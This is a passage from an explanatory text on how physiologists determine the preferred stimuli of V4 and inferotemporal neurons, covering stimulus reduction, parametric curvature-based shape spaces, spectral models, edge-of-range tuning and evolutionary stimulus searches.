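The responses of neighbouring cells are better evidence that a critical feature is real. If the ellipse with a projection or the pear shape were an accident of noise or of one experimenter's choices, the next cell along the electrode would have no reason to respond to it too. Yet cells throughout the depth of the cortex responded to the feature found for one of them, while cells half a millimetre to the side did not. In a later series of filmed experiments, the cortex around the electrode site darkened for the full critical feature, and not for its simpler components, in 11 of 13 cases. Tanaka also pointed out that several studies with fixed sets of arbitrary objects had failed to find any similarity between neighbours. The similarity appeared when neighbours were tested with a feature tailored to one cell. Cells in one column might all prefer star-like shapes but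 differ in the number of points, for example, so they would respond best to different objects in an arbitrary set.

These findings show that critical features capture something real that nearby cells share, but not that they are the cells' preferred stimuli. Clustering is evidence against a chance result, but cells with similar tuning also share local optima. Suppose every cell in a column is like the model unit, each tuned to a slightly different face, and a reduction that starts from the fire extinguisher ends at the handle for the first cell. The handle will probably drive the neighbouring cells too, because their tuning is similar, while cells in the next column, tuned to something else, will not respond to it. The experimenter will then find what looks like a column for sharp protrusions, even though its cells are tuned to faces.

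To distinguish the two, an experimenter has to test the column with a stimulus very different from the critical feature and see whether it evokes a stronger response. Fujita and colleagues' control pictures don't provide this test, because they chose pictures that had failed to drive the first cell.

### Does the cell need both parts?

Even when reduction finds the right picture, it is easy to overinterpret the result. The pear cell responded strongly to the head and body together but to neither alone. It therefore seems to require a conjunction, meaning that it fires if and only if both parts are present. *Responses to compound objects in monkey inferotemporal cortex* (Sripati and Olson, 2010) describes this as the common view of IT neurons in general and disputes it.

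To put the claim as arithmetic, let *f*(A) and *f*(B) be the responses to two parts on their own and *f*(AB) the response to the whole, all relative to the firing rate with a blank screen. If the cell adds its responses to the parts, then *f*(AB) − *f*(A) − *f*(B) = 0. For the pear, with the response to the whole shape set at 100, the result is 100 − 0 − 0 = 100, so adding the responses to the parts accounts for none of the response to the whole.

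Sripati and Olson found that, for objects made of discrete parts, the response to the whole equaled the sum of the responses to the parts. This need not contradict the result with the pear, because the pear's head and body run into each other, and an experimenter cannot separate them without changing them. Cutting off the head also removes the concave neck and closes the body with a new piece of contour. The cell may therefore have stopped responding because of the missing neck or the new contour, rather than the absence of the head itself. The other tests fit this explanation fairly well, since a straight neck reduced the response by 85% although the head and body were both still there. But a square head also abolished the response, so the tests don't settle the matter.

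*Symmetric Objects Become Special in Perception Because of Generic Computations in Neurons* (2017) avoided isolated parts for this reason. The study built many whole objects from a few parts, showed only the whole objects, and calculated each part's contribution from the responses. A simple sum of these contributions correlated with the measured responses at 0.68 on average across 180 IT neurons. Squaring that correlation shows that the sum accounts for a little under half of the variation. Some of the remainder is noise, which no model could predict, so conjunctions of parts can account for at most part of it.

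A threshold can also make a cell that adds its inputs look like one that needs a conjunction. Suppose each of an object's two parts provides 30 units of input, and the cell fires in proportion to the input above 30. Either part alone then evokes no response, and the two together evoke a response of 30. A third part that provides 30 units could replace either of them, because the cell needs only enough input, whatever its source. Reduction can't distinguish this cell from one that needs the conjunction, because the experimenter removes parts from one object and doesn't try to replace them with parts of another.

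*Using compositionality to understand parts in whole objects* (2022), a review, cites considerable evidence that the neural response to several objects is a weighted sum of the responses to each. But it also cites a study in which responses to objects in familiar arrangements departed further from that sum than responses to objects in unfamiliar ones. Parts that an animal has often seen together may come to act as a unit. Faces are the most familiar arrangement, which may help explain why Tanaka's group found them the hardest objects to simplify.

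For the pear cell, then, the table shows only that this shape drives the cell strongly and that these altered shapes drive it less. Tanaka similarly wrote that one can define selectivity only by listing the changes tested and how much each one reduced the response. Saying that the cell "detects a head on a body" adds a theory of how it combines its inputs, which the reduction did not test.

### What a drawing cannot predict

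A critical feature is a drawing with a description in words, and it does not predict the cell's response to an untested picture. Owaki, Vidal-Naquet and colleagues (2018) made this criticism of reduction in *Searching for visual features that explain response variance of face neurons*. They worked at RIKEN, where Tanaka had developed the method, and tried a different way of finding partial features.

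Owaki and colleagues cut 560,000 small fragments out of photographs and used a computer to compare each one with 104 pictures of objects for which they already had responses from IT. They scored how closely the local orientations and colours of each fragment matched those in some part of each picture. If a fragment is the feature that the cells respond to, pictures that contain a good match should have evoked strong responses. For each recording site, the researchers kept the fragment whose scores correlated best with the responses. The average correlation was 0.68.

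With 560,000 candidates, some fragment will fit a set of 104 responses quite well by luck. To check for this, they also searched with 500 pictures and tested the best-fitting fragment on 500 others. The correlation fell only from 0.59 to 0.53, so most of the fit was genuine. Tanaka's group, by contrast, made the variants of the pear after the reduction to explore the cell's selectivity further, and a drawing gives no numerical prediction to compare with the responses. The fragments also have limits, because the responses were averages over groups of neighbouring cells, all in regions that prefer faces, and a fragment that predicts the ranking of 500 objects is not necessarily the image that would make the cells fire most.

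Reduction also makes it hard to compare responses across cells, because each cell is tested with its own tailored set of pictures. To find out whether groups of cells represent categories of objects, Tanaka's group went back to a fixed set of 1,084 pictures (Tanaka 2017, *Object Recognition in Inferotemporal Cortex*). They recorded from one or two cells at a time over several months, 674 cells in all. Objects of the same category tended to evoke similar patterns of response across these cells. Based on the earlier reductions, Tanaka still held that individual cells respond to moderately complex features.

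## What can a parametric shape space show about a V4 or IT neuron?

A physiologist can also decide how the test shapes will differ before knowing which objects a cell responds to. The physiologist chooses a few quantities, such as how sharply the outline bends and on which side of the shape, then makes shapes that cover the possible values as evenly as possible and shows the whole set to every cell. Each shape's values make it a point in a parametric shape space. A tuning function, which is a formula fitted to a cell's responses, gives an expected firing rate for every point in the space, including shapes the cell was never shown.

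But the physiologist has to guess which quantities matter before recording. If a cell's firing depends on something the shapes do not vary, the fit cannot reveal it.

### Fourier descriptors and curved gratings

In 1983 Eric Schwartz, working with Desimone, Albright and Gross, tested IT cells with outlines known as Fourier descriptors. An elementary descriptor is a circle with evenly spaced bumps, whose number is its frequency and whose height is its amplitude. Adding descriptors of different frequencies can produce any closed outline, much as adding pure tones can produce any sound. Some cells responded only to a particular range of frequencies, and this held across a considerable range of sizes.

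If a cell's responses added up the way descriptors add up to form an outline, a few dozen measurements would predict its response to every outline. In 1990 Albright and Gross tested composite outlines and found that a cell's response to one was far from the sum of its responses to the separate descriptors. The cells were tuned to frequency, but this tuning described only how they responded to regularly bumpy circles.

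Physiologists continued to generate shapes with Fourier descriptors. Kayaert, Wagemans and Vogels (2011), in *Encoding of Complexity, Shape, and Curvature by Macaque Infero-Temporal Neurons*, analysed responses to these shapes with multidimensional scaling, which places shapes farther apart on a map the more differently the cells respond to them. This map differed in important ways from one based on the images themselves. Equal steps in the shape formula may therefore change the neurons' responses by different amounts, so a set of evenly spaced shapes may sample the neurons' preferences unevenly.

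In two studies published in 1993 and 1996, Jack Gallant and colleagues tested V4 cells with curved gratings. An ordinary grating consists of parallel stripes. Gallant's group added polar gratings, made of rings, spokes or spirals, and hyperbolic gratings, whose stripes bend away from one another. Many V4 cells responded selectively to these patterns, which suggested that they were sensitive to curvature. But a grating fills the receptive field with many curves at once, so a strong response to rings does not show which arc drives the cell or where that arc lies. V2 cells also showed this sensitivity. In *A comparative study of shape representation in macaque visual areas V2 and V4*, Hegdé and Van Essen (2007) showed cells in both areas the same bars, angles, arcs, intersections and curved gratings, and each shape characteristic they tested substantially changed the responses in both.

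### Building 366 shapes from arcs and corners

Anitha Pasupathy and Charles Connor of Johns Hopkins University tested V4 cells with single angles and curves instead of gratings. In 1999 they reported that the cells were systematically tuned to the orientation and sharpness of these features (recounted in Pasupathy, 2006). They then tested whether the tuning persisted when the curve was part of a complete outline.

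Pasupathy and Connor (2001), in *Shape Representation in Area V4*, gave each shape two, three or four projections, at least 90 degrees apart. Each projection ended in a sharp corner or a medium curve, and concave or convex arcs joined it to the next. These rules produced crescents, teardrops, triangles, stars and many shapes without names. If each of eight stretches of outline could take any of five curvatures, there would be 5^8 = 390,625 combinations. The rules kept the set to 51 basic shapes, including two discs. Pasupathy and Connor rotated these in steps of 45 degrees and left out duplicates, which gave 366 stimuli.

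The awake monkeys earned juice by looking steadily at a small spot for 3.75 seconds while five shapes appeared one after another for half a second each. All the shapes had the colour that had evoked the strongest response from the cell in preliminary tests, and their size depended on the average size of receptive fields in that part of V4. Showing the full set five times took 366 of these trials, or about 23 minutes of fixation, not counting breaks.

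Pasupathy and Connor isolated 409 neurons and chose 222 that responded to curves, angles, ellipses or stars in preliminary tests. They recorded from 109 of these long enough to show the whole stimulus set at least three times. Because the procedure took a long time, they often skipped cells that seemed sensitive only to the orientation of a bar. They expected an unbiased sample of V4 to contain many such cells.

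*Clustered functional domains for curves and corners in cortical area V4* (2021) reported that, of 535 neurons in the patches of cortex it examined, 346 responded significantly more to curves and corners than to single bars, and only 8 preferred bars. Since V4 cells with similar preferences cluster together, the proportions in a few patches may not hold for the whole area.

### From an outline to a predicted firing rate

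To turn a shape into numbers, Pasupathy and Connor cut its outline wherever the curvature changed abruptly. This gave four to eight fragments, each with roughly constant curvature. They divided long convex arcs, such as the edge of a disc, into 45-degree sections. They described each fragment by its curvature and its angular position, which is its direction from the shape's centre of mass, with 0 degrees at the right and 90 at the top.

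Curvature is the rate at which an outline changes direction as one moves along it. For a circle it is 1 divided by the radius. A perfect corner changes direction at a single point, so its curvature is infinite, which no fitting program can use. Pasupathy and Connor therefore converted the raw curvature *c* into a squashed curvature *c*′:

*c*′ = 2 / (1 + e^(−*ac*)) − 1, with *a* = 0.125

A straight edge gets a value of 0, a corner pointing outwards gets 1, and a corner pointing inwards gets −1. The unit of length is the estimated radius of the receptive field, so an arc with one eighth of that radius has a raw curvature of 8. The formula converts raw curvatures of 8, 16 and 32 to 0.46, 0.76 and 0.96. Very tight curves fall close together near 1, which makes sense because, below a certain size, the eye cannot distinguish a rounded tip from a corner. Curvature values in the set ranged from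 −0.31 to 1.0, so the shapes included shallow dents but no sharp ones.

The tuning function has the form of a hill over these two dimensions. For a fragment with curvature *c*′ at angle *θ*, the predicted response is

*g*(*c*′, *θ*) = *k* · exp(−(*c*′ − *μ*₁)² / 2*σ*₁²) · exp(−(*θ* − *μ*₂)² / 2*σ*₂²)

*k* is the height of the hill, *μ*₁ and *μ*₂ give the position of its peak, and *σ*₁ and *σ*₂ are its widths. Each exponential is a Gaussian, or bell curve, that equals 1 at the peak and falls towards 0 on both sides. The prediction for a whole shape is the largest *g* among its several fragments.

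Suppose an invented cell has its peak at a curvature of 0.8 and an angle of 45 degrees, with widths of 0.2 and 30 degrees. A fragment with a curvature of 0.6 at 60 degrees is one width from the peak in curvature, which gives a factor of 0.61, and half a width away in angle, which gives 0.88. Their product, about 0.54, is the predicted response as a fraction of the maximum. If the same shape also has a fragment with a curvature of 0.9 at 40 degrees, the prediction for the whole shape rises to that fragment's value, 0.87, and the weaker fragment makes no difference. Pasupathy and Connor obtained similar tuning functions when they added up the fragments' contributions instead.

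A computer found the five numbers for each cell by minimizing the squared differences between predicted and measured responses. A search like this can stop at a local optimum, just as a reduction can. Pasupathy and Connor ran it from many starting points spread evenly over the space and kept the best result. This is easy when each run takes a little computing time and no recording time.

### What the fits showed

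One cell fired up to 38 spikes a second above its background rate, and the shapes that drove it best included crescents, triangles, teardrops and four-pronged figures. They all had a sharp convex corner at the bottom left. The cell's fitted tuning peaked at an angular position of 229.6 degrees, with a width of 26.7 degrees, and at a curvature of 1.0. A physiologist who simplified an object for this cell might have ended with a teardrop or a triangle, depending on the object, and would have had no reason to suspect that the other shape also drove the cell.

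Almost no cells in the sample responded strongly to just one kind of overall shape. Pasupathy and Connor sorted the shapes by their number of projections, and only 2 of 109 cells had all their responses above half the maximum within one of these groups. The neighbouring fragments often mattered as well. The cell just described responded much better when the corner at the bottom left was next to a dent at the bottom. Pasupathy and Connor included such effects by adding the curvatures of the two adjacent fragments as extra dimensions, which raised the correlation between predicted and measured responses for this cell from 0.70 to 0.82.

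| Tuning function | Median correlation with the responses of 109 V4 cells |
|---|---|
| Curvature and position of one fragment | 0.46 |
| The same, plus the curvature of both neighbours | 0.57 |
| Two of these larger functions added together | 0.64 |
| Orientation of edges | 0.21 |
| Orientation and elongation of the whole shape | 0.24 |
| Orientation, length and width of the whole shape | 0.29 |

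A correlation of 0.57 accounts for only about a third of the variation in the responses, but Pasupathy and Connor estimated that 41.6% of the variation was noise, as there were no more than five repetitions of each shape. The function with neighbouring fragments explained about 55% of the remaining variation, and the sum of two such functions explained about 70%. The function with neighbours also predicted responses to shapes that were not used to fit it. When it was fitted to two thirds of the shapes, the median correlation was 0.61 for those shapes and 0.48 for the rest.

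Because recording time was limited, Pasupathy and Connor showed many shapes rather than repeating each one many times. Among the stronger responses, the standard error averaged about a quarter of the response, so noise could easily have determined which shape ranked first for a cell. The peak of the fitted model is more reliable because the fit uses all 366 average responses. But the peak describes only a fragment of a shape, and the model predicts an equally strong response to every shape that contains that fragment.

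### Position on the shape and position on the retina

A cell could respond best to shapes with a corner at the top right simply because the top right of its receptive field is the most sensitive part. To test this, Pasupathy and Connor showed 33 cells an effective shape and an ineffective one at several places in the receptive field. In every cell, the effective shape evoked the strongest response across positions. In 29 cells tuned to sharp corners, they also moved the tip of a teardrop relative to its body and changed the direction in which it pointed. In 23 of these cells, the best arrangement shifted so that the tip stayed on about the same side of the shape, whichever way it pointed. The tuning therefore seemed to depend on position relative to the shape's centre.

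However, comparing one good shape with one bad one is a weak test. In *The Fine Structure of Shape Tuning in Area V4*, Nandy, Sharpee and colleagues (2013) joined three short bars end to end into 72 patterns, ranging from a straight line to a C, and flashed them for 16 milliseconds each at 25 places in the receptive field. Of the 93 V4 cells they analysed, 80 were selective for shape. As in the earlier work, the best and worst patterns kept their order across the receptive field. But responses to the full set showed that only cells preferring straight or gently curved lines preferred the same orientation everywhere. Cells that preferred tight curves did so throughout the receptive field, but often at a different orientation in each place.

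Nandy and colleagues explained this with the responses to single bars shown on a finer grid. Cells that preferred straight lines had the same best bar orientation throughout the receptive field, while in cells that preferred tight curves the best orientation changed from place to place. A curve drives such a cell well if each piece of the curve has the orientation the cell prefers at that spot. When the curve moves, its pieces fall on spots where the cell prefers other orientations, so a curve rotated to match them drives the cell better. A cell can therefore prefer curves by pooling signals from earlier areas for different orientations at different spots, without any mechanism that measures curvature.

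For a cell like this, "a sharp curve pointing up" is an incomplete description of the preferred stimulus, because the cell's preference depends on where the shape falls on the retina. This was unexpected, according to *How Invariant Feature Selectivity Is Achieved in Cortex*, because tolerance for changes in position and the complexity of preferred features increase together from one area to the next. Within V4, however, the cells that preferred the tightest curves tolerated the least movement. Tight curves are also rarer than gentle ones in natural scenes, according to the same review, but Pasupathy and Connor gave every shape except the discs at least two tight projections. Their set covers the possible outlines quite evenly, but doesn't match how often a monkey sees them outside the laboratory.

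### Are curvature and position the right dimensions?

A good fit shows that a description works for the shapes tested, but a different description might work as well. Pasupathy and Connor left out the direction in which a fragment points and its distance from the centre because neither improved the fits much. Neither could have improved them much with this set of shapes, since most curves pointed straight outwards and fragments of the same kind lay at similar distances. *The Roles of Endstopped and Curvature Tuned Computations in a Hierarchical Representation of 2D Shape*, which describes a computer model of the pathway, includes distance because moving a fragment closer to the centre changes the shape even if its angle stays the same.

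The proposal that differed most from theirs did not use outlines. In 2006, David, Hayden and Gallant argued in *Spectral receptive field properties explain shape selectivity in area V4* that one simple model could explain many results that earlier V4 studies had obtained with small, idiosyncratic sets of stimuli. Any image is a sum of gratings, each with an orientation, a spacing, a strength and a phase, which specifies where its light stripes fall. The power spectrum lists the strength at every orientation and spacing but leaves out the phase. In the spectral model, a V4 cell's response is a weighted sum of these strengths. Such a cell needs only the kind of signals that V1 provides. Moving an image changes only the phases, so the model also explains why V4 cells tolerate changes in position.

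Oleskiw, Pasupathy and Bair (2014), in *Spectral receptive fields do not explain tuning for boundary curvature in V4*, pointed out that a spectral cell, which responds only to an image's power spectrum, must respond equally to an image and the same image turned by 180 degrees. This can be tested directly, for example with a teardrop pointing up and one pointing down. Turning the image replaces *F*(*u*, *v*), the complex number that gives the strength and phase of one grating in the image, with *F*(−*u*, −*v*). For any real image, these two numbers have the same magnitude and phases of opposite sign. The power spectrum keeps only the magnitude, so it is the same for both images.

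Oleskiw and colleagues tested the spectral model on the same 109 cells, using the 42 shapes that the monkeys had seen at all eight orientations. The correlation between responses to shapes and to their 180-degree rotations was 0.54 in one cell, 0.00 in another, and −0.39 in a third. A positive correlation alone does not support the spectral model, because some shapes evoke stronger responses than others at every orientation, so they compared it with the correlation for other rotations. The two were about the same in 68 of the 109 cells. Simulated spectral cells with realistic noise had much higher correlations for 180-degree rotations than the real cells did.

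They also fitted both models to 75% of the shapes and tested them on the rest. The spectral model had 153 adjustable weights, while the curvature model with neighbouring fragments had 9 parameters. The spectral model did better on the shapes used for fitting, but on the new shapes the curvature model predicted the responses of 77 of the 109 cells better. The spectral model's extra weights had partly fitted the noise. A few cells behaved as the spectral model predicts, and one of them responded mainly to shapes stretched horizontally. The spectral model explained 54% of the variation in this cell's responses, and the curvature model about 20%.

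The choice of cells and shapes favoured the curvature model, because Pasupathy and Connor had selected cells that responded to complex shapes and had built the shapes from curves. Oleskiw and colleagues reply that the spectral model did better on these data than in the original study, with a mean correlation of 0.43 compared with 0.32. The rotation test is the stronger argument, because the spectral model predicts the same response to a shape and its 180-degree rotation, whatever its weights. The test rules out the spectral model for most of these cells, but it cannot show how common spectral cells are in V4 as a whole.

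Rejecting one rival model also does not establish that V4 cells compute curvature. Oleskiw and colleagues mention a model by Charles Cadieu and others (2007) that fitted the same responses about as well as the curvature model. It combines oriented line segments in several stages, with no explicit measure of curvature and no object-centred coordinates. The choice between the two models hardly matters for predicting how a cell responds to another silhouette of the same kind. But it matters a great deal for finding the preferred stimulus, because models that make similar predictions for 366 silhouettes may make different predictions for all other stimuli.

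One such disagreement comes from *Curvature-processing domains in primate V4* (2020), which describes ten neighbouring cells that responded much better to a full circle than to half of one. If the response depended only on the best fragment, a half circle containing that fragment would work as well as the full circle. Six of the ten also responded well to hexagons, which have straight edges and corners. For these cells, a closed, roughly round outline seems to matter more than the curvature of any one piece.

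The 2001 data also don't show whether V4 cells are tuned to absolute curvature or to curvature relative to the size of the shape. A large circle has a lower absolute curvature than a small one, but the same relative curvature. Pasupathy and Connor scaled all their shapes to the receptive field and did not vary their size for a given cell, so they could not separate the two. Enlarging the shapes can separate them, because a cell tuned to absolute curvature should then prefer a different fragment. Yasmine El-Shamayleh and Pasupathy reported such an experiment in 2016, and found that relative curvature better explained the responses of most V4 cells.

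### Reading a shape from many cells

Even cells with mediocre fits can together give a good description of an outline. Pasupathy and Connor (2002), in *Population coding of shape in area V4*, weighted the fitted peak of each of 109 cells by the cell's response to a particular shape, then added up the results over all combinations of curvature and position. To fill gaps in the sample, they added seven imaginary copies of each cell, rotated in steps of 45 degrees, for a total of 872 cells. The sum had between three and eight peaks, which corresponded to the main corners, curves and dents of the shape. Across 49 shapes, the median error was 0.07 in squashed curvature and about 4 degrees in position, small enough to redraw most of the shapes recognizably. Broad curves came out too sharp, and the method did not always distinguish sharp projections from medium ones.

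For individual cells, the correlation between the tuning function and the responses ranged from 0.11 to 0.81, so the function explained between 1% and 66% of the variation. The reconstruction works because errors in different cells partly cancel. It is good evidence that V4 carries information about the parts of an outline. Pasupathy and Connor argue that the sum would have been flat or noisy if each cell represented whole shapes. But the reconstruction doesn't establish that any particular cell's peak is its preferred stimulus, and they acknowledge that they may have missed the true peak in many cells because they used so few levels of curvature and no straight edges.

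### Contour fragments in IT

Scott Brincat and Connor extended this approach to posterior IT in 2004. Connor (2007) describes IT cells, like those in V4, as selective for the curvature and orientation of contour fragments, with different responses to bulges and dents and a bias towards sharper curves. A single best fragment is not enough to predict a posterior IT cell's response, because some fragments excite the cell and others inhibit it. The model therefore combines several tuning functions, some with negative weights. This agrees with the suppression that Tanaka's group found when they simplified objects, and the negative weights can capture the suppressing features that simplification discards.

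The model's predictions depend on how it combines the parts. If one part evokes 20 spikes a second and another evokes 10, taking the larger response predicts 20 for the two together, summing predicts 30, and averaging predicts 15. De Baene (2008), in *Experience-Related Effects on the Response Selectivity of Macaque Inferior Temporal Neurons*, tested IT cells with shapes made of two parts joined by a thin line and found that the average predicted the responses almost perfectly. If this held for all objects, adding a second good part could never raise the response above that to the better part alone. However, the parts were small and close together, and the monkeys had not learned to tell the combinations apart. De Baene cites other experiments, with monkeys trained on such combinations, in which the response to the whole was not a simple function of the responses to the parts.

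Other physiologists varied whole shapes along a few dimensions. In *Inferotemporal neurons represent low-dimensional configurations of parameterized shapes*, Op de Beeck, Wagemans and Vogels (2001) found that the similarities among IT cells' responses to the shapes matched the arrangement of the shapes in the parametric space. In De Baene's larger sets, the cells kept the rough order of the similarities but not the distances, and they were much more sensitive to how deeply an outline was indented than to some of the other changes. Op de Beeck and colleagues used only eight shapes, arranged in a square, and De Baene notes that each lay at the end of some dimension. That arrangement could not show whether a cell preferred an extreme shape or one in between.

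### When the best shape is at the edge of the set

To show that a neuron's response has a maximum along some dimension, an experimenter needs to find a value that evokes a stronger response than values on both sides of it. The peak then lies somewhere between those two outer values. If the strongest response comes at the end of the tested range, the response might keep rising beyond it.

IT neurons very often respond most strongly to shapes at the extremes of a parametric space. Greet Kayaert and colleagues reported in 2005 that IT cells tested with simple shapes, such as rectangles and triangles, responded most strongly on average to extreme values of parameters such as taper and the curvature of the main axis. De Baene, Elsie Premereur and Rufin Vogels used five sets of 25 more complex shapes in work first published in 2007, and the great majority of cells preferred a shape at the edge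 of the set. De Baene cites similar results for faces, with responses that rose steadily with the degree of caricature, the face's aspect ratio, or the distance between the eyes. Winrich Freiwald and colleagues described the same pattern in 2009 for cartoon faces that varied along many dimensions.

Some cells would respond most to a shape at the edge of the space by chance alone. In a 5 by 5 grid, 16 of the 25 shapes lie on the edge, so a cell with no preference would have its highest average response there 64% of the time. With ten dimensions and five values on each, only 0.6% of the combinations lie away from every edge. But chance cannot explain responses that climb steadily from one end of a dimension to the other.

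A more likely reason is that the whole set lies to one side of the cell's true peak. Suppose an experimenter varies one quantity from −1 to 1, and two hypothetical cells have Gaussian tuning functions that peak outside this range.

| | Cell A | Cell B |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the true peak | 3 | 6 |
| Width of the tuning function | 2 | 2.83 |
| Response at −1 (spikes a second) | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Response at 0 | 10.7 | 10.1 |
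| Response at 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Response at the true peak | 33 | 95 |

Within the tested range, the two cells never differ by more than about 0.7 spikes a second. That difference is too small to detect with a standard error of 1.3, as in the earlier example of ten presentations. Yet one cell reaches 60% of its maximum and the other only 21%. Fitting a curve will still give a peak for each cell, but the peak's location depends almost entirely on the assumption that the tuning function is Gaussian.

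The same problem affects some of the V4 cells from 2001. For a number of cells that preferred dents, the fitted peak lay below −0.31, outside the tested range, and Pasupathy and Connor explain that only the flank of the Gaussian matched the data. They concede that their stimuli "may have fallen well outside the true shape-tuning peak" of many cells. No peak can lie beyond 1.0, at the other end of the scale, because an outline cannot bend more sharply than it does at a corner. But the squashed scale gives every corner a value of 1.0, whether it is a right angle or a needle, so a peak there doesn't show how pointed the best corner is.

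De Baene and colleagues considered another explanation, that cells might adapt to the range of stimuli they receive, because the same shapes had been shown hundreds of times in rapid succession. They tested this in 40 IT cells, showing nine shapes from a wide range in one block and nine from half that range in another. Five shapes appeared in both blocks, and the cells distinguished these better when the range was narrow. On an index that runs from 0 (equal responses to all shapes) to 1 (a response to only one shape), the mean was 0.16 for the narrow range and 0.12 for the wide one. The difference appeared only after about 70 presentations of each shape, which suggests that the cells were adapting.

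The effect was small compared with the steady rise towards the extremes, so adaptation on this scale probably does not explain the edge preferences. De Baene acknowledges that adaptation might be stronger in monkeys that see the same shapes every day. The width of a tuning function depends partly on the other shapes in the set, so two laboratories that test the same cell with different ranges will probably measure different widths.

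If responses are still rising at the edge of the range, extending it soon changes what the dimension means. For example, a rectangle tapered far enough becomes a triangle, which has one corner fewer. De Baene and colleagues limited the wide range so that the extreme shapes would not acquire new features. To follow a rising response further, a physiologist has to make new shapes while still recording from the cell, and needs some rule for choosing among the many ways a shape can change.

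## How does an evolutionary algorithm let the neuron choose the next shapes?

In an evolutionary search, a physiologist makes new shapes during the recording, using the neuron's responses to one batch to create the next. Shapes already shown serve as parents. A computer copies them with random changes, the monkey sees the copies, and the neuron's responses determine the next parents. Connor's laboratory brought this method to IT and V4 more than thirty years after the first attempts to use a neuron's firing to change the picture in front of the animal.

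### Adjusting every point at once

Harth and Tzanakou (1974) described one of these early methods in *Alopex*. They wanted to map the receptive fields of visual neurons without guessing beforehand what the cells preferred. The picture is a grid of points, each with its own brightness. At every step all the points change a little, and the computer compares the new response with the previous one. A point that has just become brighter gets brighter still if the response rose, and darker if it fell. In simplified form, with *I*ᵢ(*n*) for the brightness of point *i* at step *n*, *R*(*n*) for the response, and *γ* for a constant that sets the step size, the rule is

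*I*ᵢ(*n*+1) = *I*ᵢ(*n*) + *γ* · [*I*ᵢ(*n*) − *I*ᵢ(*n*−1)] · [*R*(*n*) − *R*(*n*−1)] + random noise

The product of the two brackets is positive when the point's brightness and the cell's response changed in the same direction. Over many steps, the points that affect the response drift towards the brightness that makes the cell fire, while the others vary randomly. The method thus estimates the gradient from the responses alone.

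The estimate for each point is weak because the change in the response reflects all the points at once. If 100 points affect the cell equally and all change at random, each one accounts for 1% of the variation in the response, a correlation of 0.1. Even if the neuron were free of noise, an experimenter would need about 400 presentations to be fairly sure which way to adjust one particular point. With 10,000 points, that rises to about 40,000 presentations, or 11 hours at one picture a second. Alopex instead adds up many unreliable adjustments, which become less reliable as the picture is divided into more points.

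Földiák (2001), in *Stimulus optimisation in primary visual cortex*, also adjusted the image during the recording to raise a cell's firing rate. V1 suits this method because its receptive fields are small, so a fairly coarse image is enough. Parts of a random pattern will also often line up with the orientation a cell prefers, which gives the procedure a weak response to build on.

IT cells usually don't respond to random dots, so the difference between the responses to two successive patterns is just noise, and the points drift aimlessly. Gross had the same difficulty in 1967. The computer can avoid this problem by varying shapes instead of points. A few dozen numbers can specify a shape, and every setting of those numbers produces a coherent object, so even a random first batch may contain something that makes an IT cell fire.

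### Breeding solid shapes

Yamane, Carlson and colleagues (2008) did this in *A neural code for three-dimensional object shape in macaque inferotemporal cortex*. Most earlier parametric studies had used flat silhouettes or line patterns. Yamane and colleagues used computer-drawn solid shapes with bulges, dents and ridges, and depth cues that made them look three-dimensional. The search ran as follows:

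1. The computer made 50 random shapes. The monkey saw each one five times, and the computer averaged the responses.
2. It sorted the shapes into ten bins by the strength of the response.
3. It put together a second generation, typically from ten new random shapes and four descendants of the shapes in each bin, which again makes 50.
4. Each descendant was a morph of its parent. A local morph changed one region of the surface, and a global morph changed the shape as a whole. The stronger the parent's response, the smaller the change.
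5. The monkey saw the new generation, and the cycle continued for 8 to 10 generations in all.

With 50 shapes, five presentations of each and one second per presentation, a generation takes 250 seconds. Ten generations take 2,500 seconds, or about 42 minutes, if the monkey never looks away. In that time the monkey sees 500 shapes, of which 140 are random and 360 are descendants of earlier shapes.

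An evolutionary search is no quicker per shape than Pasupathy and Connor's fixed set in V4, but it can present more shapes that drive the cell strongly. Suppose that only 2% of random shapes drive a cell to more than half its maximum response. Five hundred random shapes would then include about ten such shapes. Over its nine later generations, an evolutionary search makes 180 descendants of shapes in the upper five bins. If half of them still drive the cell strongly, the experimenter has about 90 good shapes to compare.

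The size of the morphs matters because the effects of changes along different dimensions multiply. If a cell's tuning is Gaussian, a shape one standard deviation from the peak in a single dimension still evokes 61% of the maximal response, but a shape one standard deviation away in each of five dimensions evokes only 8%. Large random changes to a good shape would therefore nearly always reduce the response sharply, and the experimenter would learn little about which change was responsible. If a shape already evokes a weak response, the response can't fall much further, and a large change may produce a better shape.

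How strongly the search favours shapes that evoke high firing rates depends on how the experimenter sets the bins. Suppose ten bins divide the range of firing rates equally, and one shape out of 50 falls in the top bin and 20 in the bottom bin. The top shape gets four descendants, while each of the bottom 20 gets 0.2 on average, a twentyfold difference. If every bin instead held five shapes, each shape would get 0.8 descendants on average, whatever its response, and only the smaller morphs would favour shapes that evoke stronger responses. The paper's Results and Methods sections describe the selection of parents differently, so the exact strength of this preference is uncertain.

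Noise affects the choice of parents too. With only five presentations of each shape, some will reach a high bin by luck. Testing the four descendants of a lucky shape takes only 20 seconds, and if the parent's high response was just noise, the neuron will respond weakly to most of them and the line will gradually die out. A reduction lacks this safeguard because the experimenter bases every later picture on the one that seemed to work. But the lucky shape keeps its inflated average, so chance still affects which shapes rank highest at the end.

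### Escaping a poor start

An evolutionary search can also move past some of the points where a reduction gets stuck. Knoblich and Riesenhuber's face unit ended up with a handle because a reduction can only remove things, whereas a morph can add a bulge as easily as flatten one. The search also keeps breeding from weak shapes, so a line of descent can pass through shapes worse than the current best before reaching a better one.

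Each generation includes ten new random shapes, which may reveal a group of good shapes unrelated to those already found. If one random shape in 100 belongs to such a group, the first generation has a 39% chance of including at least one of them. By the tenth generation, the search has tried 140 random shapes, and the chance has risen to 76%. For a group that makes up one random shape in 1,000, it is only 13%. Adding random shapes therefore helps mainly with common groups, and a shape from the group must also evoke a response strong enough to stand out from the noise.

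The algorithm cannot find a cell's preferred stimulus if the generator, the program that draws the shapes, cannot produce it. Yamane and colleagues showed their cells solid shapes without the colours, textures and inner markings of real objects. Among these shapes, a cell that prefers two dark eyes on a pale ground might respond most to one with dents whose shadows fall in roughly the right places, and many generations would only improve the arrangement of the dents.

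### Why a map and not only a maximum?

Yamane and colleagues gave every weak bin four descendants because they wanted a dense sample of shapes around the good ones, with responses from weak to strong, so that they could work out which parts of a shape the cell depended on. Those descendants would look wasteful if the aim were only to find the shape that makes a cell fire most.

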